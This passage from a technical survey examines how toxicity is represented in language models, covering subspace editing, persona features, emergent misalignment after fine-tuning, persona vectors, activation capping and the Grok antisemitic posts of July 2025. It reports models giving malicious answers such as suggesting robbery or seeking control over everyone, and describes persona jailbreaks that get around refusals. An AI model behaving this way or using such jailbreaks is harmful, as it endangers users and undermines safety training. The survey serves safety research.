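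Duan and colleagues present GLOSS as a removal method, and it does permanently change the weights, unlike DExperts and Singh and colleagues' projection. But it edits only what MLP neurons write in the chosen layers. Attention heads, earlier layers and the input token vectors can still add the deleted directions to the hidden state, and GLOSS does not change the output vectors of the swear words. After the edit, Qwen3-8B-base keeps 56 per cent of its original toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, so either the subspace is incomplete or much of the toxicity lies elsewhere.

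A low toxicity score doesn't show whether an edit removed toxic behaviour or only suppressed it. A better test would be to train a new probe on the edited model's hidden states to see whether toxicity is still readable, then fine-tune the model on a few hundred toxic comments. If toxic behaviour returned much faster than it appears in a model that had never learned it, the edit had mostly suppressed it.

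Full removal may not be desirable. A chatbot has to recognise an insult to respond well to it, and the experiments with filtered training data suggest that models are worse at detecting toxic text when they have learned less about it.

### The case against a single linear subspace

All these methods assume that toxicity corresponds to the same few directions in every conversation. Yang and colleagues found a possible problem with this assumption when they replaced their single probe direction with a subspace of three directions in GPT-2 Medium. Most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so it was no longer clear which neurons were toxic. Yang and colleagues left this problem for later work.

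Context causes a more basic difficulty. Suppose a user says either "I'm an immigrant" or "Immigrants should be beaten up", and the chatbot replies either "Good for you!" or "That's disgusting." Let the first number in the hidden state be 1 for the call to violence and −1 for the personal remark, and let the second be 1 for the approving reply and −1 for the disgusted one.

| User's remark | Reply | Hidden state | Safe? |
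|---|---|---|---|
| Call to violence | "Good for you!" | (1, 1) | No |
| Call to violence | "That's disgusting." | (1, −1) | Yes |
| Personal remark | "Good for you!" | (−1, 1) | Yes |
| Personal remark | "That's disgusting." | (−1, −1) | No |

No straight line separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones. Any linear score a · h + b averages b over the two unsafe cases and also over the two safe cases, so it can't be higher for both unsafe cases than for both safe ones. Projection also fails, because deleting the first number removes the information about which remark the model is answering, and deleting the second removes the difference between approval and disgust.

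One alternative is to describe the safe region as a polytope, a shape with several flat faces. A hidden state is then safe if it meets every one of a list of conditions,

aᵢ · h ≤ bᵢ for each i

and each condition could stand for a different kind of harm. The boundary that SASA uses is the case with a single face. Two faces are enough for the immigrant example. The sum of the two numbers is 0 in both safe cases and 2 or −2 in the unsafe ones, so the conditions are that the sum is at most 1 and at least −1.

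A polytope also allows a gentler correction than projection, because the program can leave hidden states inside the region alone and move those outside it only as far as the nearest face. In the earlier example with "kind", "neutral" and "insult", requiring hostility to be at most zero would move the hostile conversation's hidden state from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and leave the friendly one unchanged.

A polytope is convex, so if it includes two safe hidden states, it also includes every state on the straight line between them. In a real network, some of those states may be unsafe. Adding faces also requires more labelled examples, and each extra condition could block more harmless replies.

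Networks can also solve this problem themselves. A later layer could multiply the two numbers in the immigrant example and store the product as a third number, which would be 1 for both unsafe replies and −1 for both safe ones. Toxicity would then have a single direction at that layer but not at the layer before. Failing to find a linear direction at one layer therefore doesn't rule one out at the next. Also, a direction that works for swear words may be useless for a reply like "Good for you!".

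## Toxicity as a character the model takes on

Some researchers look for toxicity in the kind of speaker a text implies, because a reply can be toxic without containing a toxic word. For example, a bigot would write "Good for you!" to approve of a call for violence. These researchers think a language model infers from the text so far who is talking and continues in that person's voice. Insults, agreement with hateful remarks and harmful advice would then appear together because they belong to the same character.

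### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model predicting the next word sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, and that this representation then influences what the model writes.

Andreas illustrates both claims with an artificial encyclopedia in which each article has one of three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without identifying the authors. Among the articles the network then wrote, 31 per cent fitted type A, 33 per cent fitted type B and 36 per cent fitted only type O. A probe identified the author type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98 per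 cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

This encyclopedia was built as a latent mixture of sources, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn to recognise sources when the data contains them. For ordinary language, Andreas cites a test of questions that are usually answered wrongly on the web. With a standard prompt, a language model gave truthful answers about 38 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained any facts about the questions.

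### Emergent misalignment

If traits come in bundles, training a model to show one bad trait should bring out others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The study's misalignment score is the share of answers to 44 test prompts that a GPT-4o grader judges malicious, illegal or unethical. It covers more than toxicity, since a politely worded plan for fraud also counts.

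To find out what had changed inside the network, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ belongs to one feature and stays the same for every text. The activation aᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present at a given token. The autoencoder for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. It learns these features without labels, by reconstructing hidden states as accurately as possible within this limit. People or language models then have to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

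The search for relevant features had three steps:

1. For each feature, the team compared the average activation on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much they had increased.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o at its middle layer with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. For the 40 features with the strongest effect, they looked for the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10 per cent. They then kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment.

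The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", was tenth in the first ranking. In a sample of WebText, GPT-2's training data, the passages that activate it most are mainly quotations from morally dubious people, such as wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions. In chat logs, it is activated by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's refusals, and most strongly by those that tell the chatbot to play an unscrupulous character. Such a prompt activates the feature more than a random harmless prompt in 96 per cent of comparisons, and more than another kind of jailbreak in 93 per cent.

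Raising the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. When a user offered it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Lowering the feature in the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. Raising it in the original model also reduced the loss on every bad-advice dataset and increased the loss on almost every good-advice one. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the feature because a more villainous speaker makes the training answers more probable.

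A little further training reversed most of the change. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent after training on secure code and to 0.5 per cent after training on correct health advice. But with health advice, the toxic persona feature did not fully return to its original level, and the resulting model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. As with DPO and the toxic neurons in GPT-2, a model can score low even when the underlying change is only partly reversed.

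### Other models and the source of the character

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. They chose features whose descriptions mentioned things such as jailbreaks, deception or mockery, then steered the well-behaved models with each one. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

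| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate, steering one feature | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The steering figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best feature and the best strength on the same eight questions. Still, randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the network.

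Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features. Many of the top pages were about fictional villains, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, even after a language model had removed web clutter and added a suitable question to each page. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time.

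The result was different when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Gemma 3 reached 10.4 per cent with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0 per cent when the pages were random. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. This would explain why a small dataset is enough, but they did not test it by changing the pretraining data.

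### Persona vectors

Unlike sparse autoencoders, which find features without a specified target, persona vectors start from a named trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Contrasting instructions make the model show the trait in one set of responses and avoid it in another. The persona vector v is the average hidden state over the first set minus the average over the second, like a toxicity direction computed from insulting and civil comments.

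A developer can use the vector v to monitor fine-tuning. If the hidden states move along v, the trait is probably getting stronger. To limit the change, the developer can subtract v whenever the model generates text, or use preventative steering, which adds v during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding v makes the training examples that show the trait more probable from the start, so training pushes the weights less in that direction.

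Both methods have drawbacks. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts) on three models, fine-tuning each on data that showed one of the traits. The strongest preventative steering left hallucination at 70 to 95 per cent, down from at least 89 per cent without steering. It had a much larger effect on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, where the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61 to 22 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

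In this case the side effect improved safety, perhaps because steering offset damage from the fine-tuning data. Sycophancy steering instead raised Llama's HarmBench figure from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, though its result on another safety test improved slightly. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects. Subtracting the hallucination vector during generation did more obvious harm, reducing Llama's coherence score to 40 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test a toxicity vector.

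Some of these directions exist before a model becomes an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early in the pretraining of Apertus-8B could still steer the finished chat model. However, the standard method does not work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait direction that researchers could recover only by using a vector from a related fine-tuned model, and it rejects the idea that each trait can simply be turned up or down.

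### The assistant's default character

An assistant's usual politeness may also be part of a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer the same questions in their default character and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average hidden state of the role-playing answers from that of the default answers to get the assistant axis, a direction along which they could measure how close a model is to its default character. Steering a base model along this axis made it more likely to describe itself as, for example, a therapist or consultant, so the assistant character seems to build on helpful human characters from the pretraining text.

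Simulated users then held conversations of up to 15 turns with the models. When the models helped with code or writing, their hidden states stayed near the assistant end of the axis. The hidden states drifted away when the user was emotionally distressed or asked about the model's own nature. In a separate test, models whose hidden states were further from the assistant end in one reply were more likely to answer a harmful request in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance alone did not determine the outcome, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

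To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is a chosen minimum, the program replaces h with

h + max(τ − v · h, 0) v

With τ = 2, capping adds 1.5v to a hidden state whose component along the axis is 0.5 and leaves one with a component of 3 unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. These jailbreaks worked on the unprotected models at least 65 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter would still work with capping. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum based on results on such jailbreaks, so the reduction would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

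### Grok in July 2025

Changing a chatbot's instructions can also alter its behaviour after its public release. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* describes posts that praised Adolf Hitler and generalised about people with Jewish surnames.

xAI traced the posts to an update on the evening of 7 July that added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. One instruction, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The Decoder adds that, by xAI's account, the instructions led Grok to mirror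 the tone of posts on X even when they were extremist.

If this account is right, the same weights produced a very different response distribution because the text before the conversation changed. Developers therefore have to measure unsafe mass again after changing a chatbot's instructions, even without new training.

The mechanism is much less clear. The instructions may have moved the hidden states towards a hateful character, or the network may have copied the wording of extremist posts in its prompt. Both explanations fit xAI's account. xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", which is true only in the sense that the update did not change the model. A model can be willing to offend without praising Hitler, so any association between the two must come from training or from the posts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*,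 likewise concludes that Grok's training probably played a part. xAI could separate the causes by running the old instructions with and without the extremist posts, then repeating both tests on a different model.

### Objections to the character account

A feature's name is an interpretation. Wang and colleagues support the name "toxic persona" with several kinds of evidence, including the jailbreak results and the style of the steered answers. But the feature also responds to offensive passages that a user merely quotes, and the tokens closest to its direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", so it could partly represent violent or offensive subject matter. Names also don't reliably predict what a feature does. Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues chose by their descriptions caused misalignment.

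Several features also contribute to the effect, and they lead to different behaviour. Of the ten found in GPT-4o, at least three concern sarcasm. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. In Gemma 2, one feature produced fantasies of being worshipped and another produced rigid rules about gender. Several characters could fit these results, but a single villain with fixed traits is too simple an explanation.

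It is harder to tell whether the character account adds anything to the latent mixture. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that training on a response makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. They cite experiments in which training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the prompts asked for insecure code. The answers were worded essentially the same as in training that did cause it, so their wording alone cannot explain the difference.

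However, a mixture of different speakers makes the same prediction. Suppose a malicious programmer answers an ordinary request with deliberately insecure code half the time, and an honest one does so 1 per cent of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is the malicious programmer by 50. But if the user asks for insecure code and both programmers supply it 90 per cent of the time, the odds don't change.

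### Predictions that differ

The two accounts make different predictions if the mixture has a few fixed sources and one source writes the whole conversation. Without such limits, a mixture can fit almost any result, because researchers can always add another source.

One way to test whether a model can compose a new character, rather than only mix existing sources, is to ask it to play a character with two traits that rarely occur together in its training text. If each of two sources shows its own trait in 80 per cent of replies and the other's in 5 per cent, independently, any mixture of the two shows both traits in only 4 per cent of replies. A model that can combine the separate traits in a new character could show both in up to 64 per cent of replies, with the traits still independent.

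Another test is how long an inferred character lasts. In the simplest mixture, early messages count as much as recent ones. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the assistant axis. The model may react mostly to recent text, which would count against both the mixture and a lasting character, but the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the last message the same and vary everything before it.

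A dialogue between a bigot and a kind nurse would test whether a model represents each speaker separately. If it does, the nurse's lines should stay kind. If it represents the whole text as coming from one source, the bigot's lines should make her next line more hostile. The same dialogue could test whether the "toxic persona" feature is labeled correctly. If the feature represents a speaker, its activation should rise during the bigot's lines and fall during the nurse's. If it represents offensive subject matter, its activation should stay high while she answers him.
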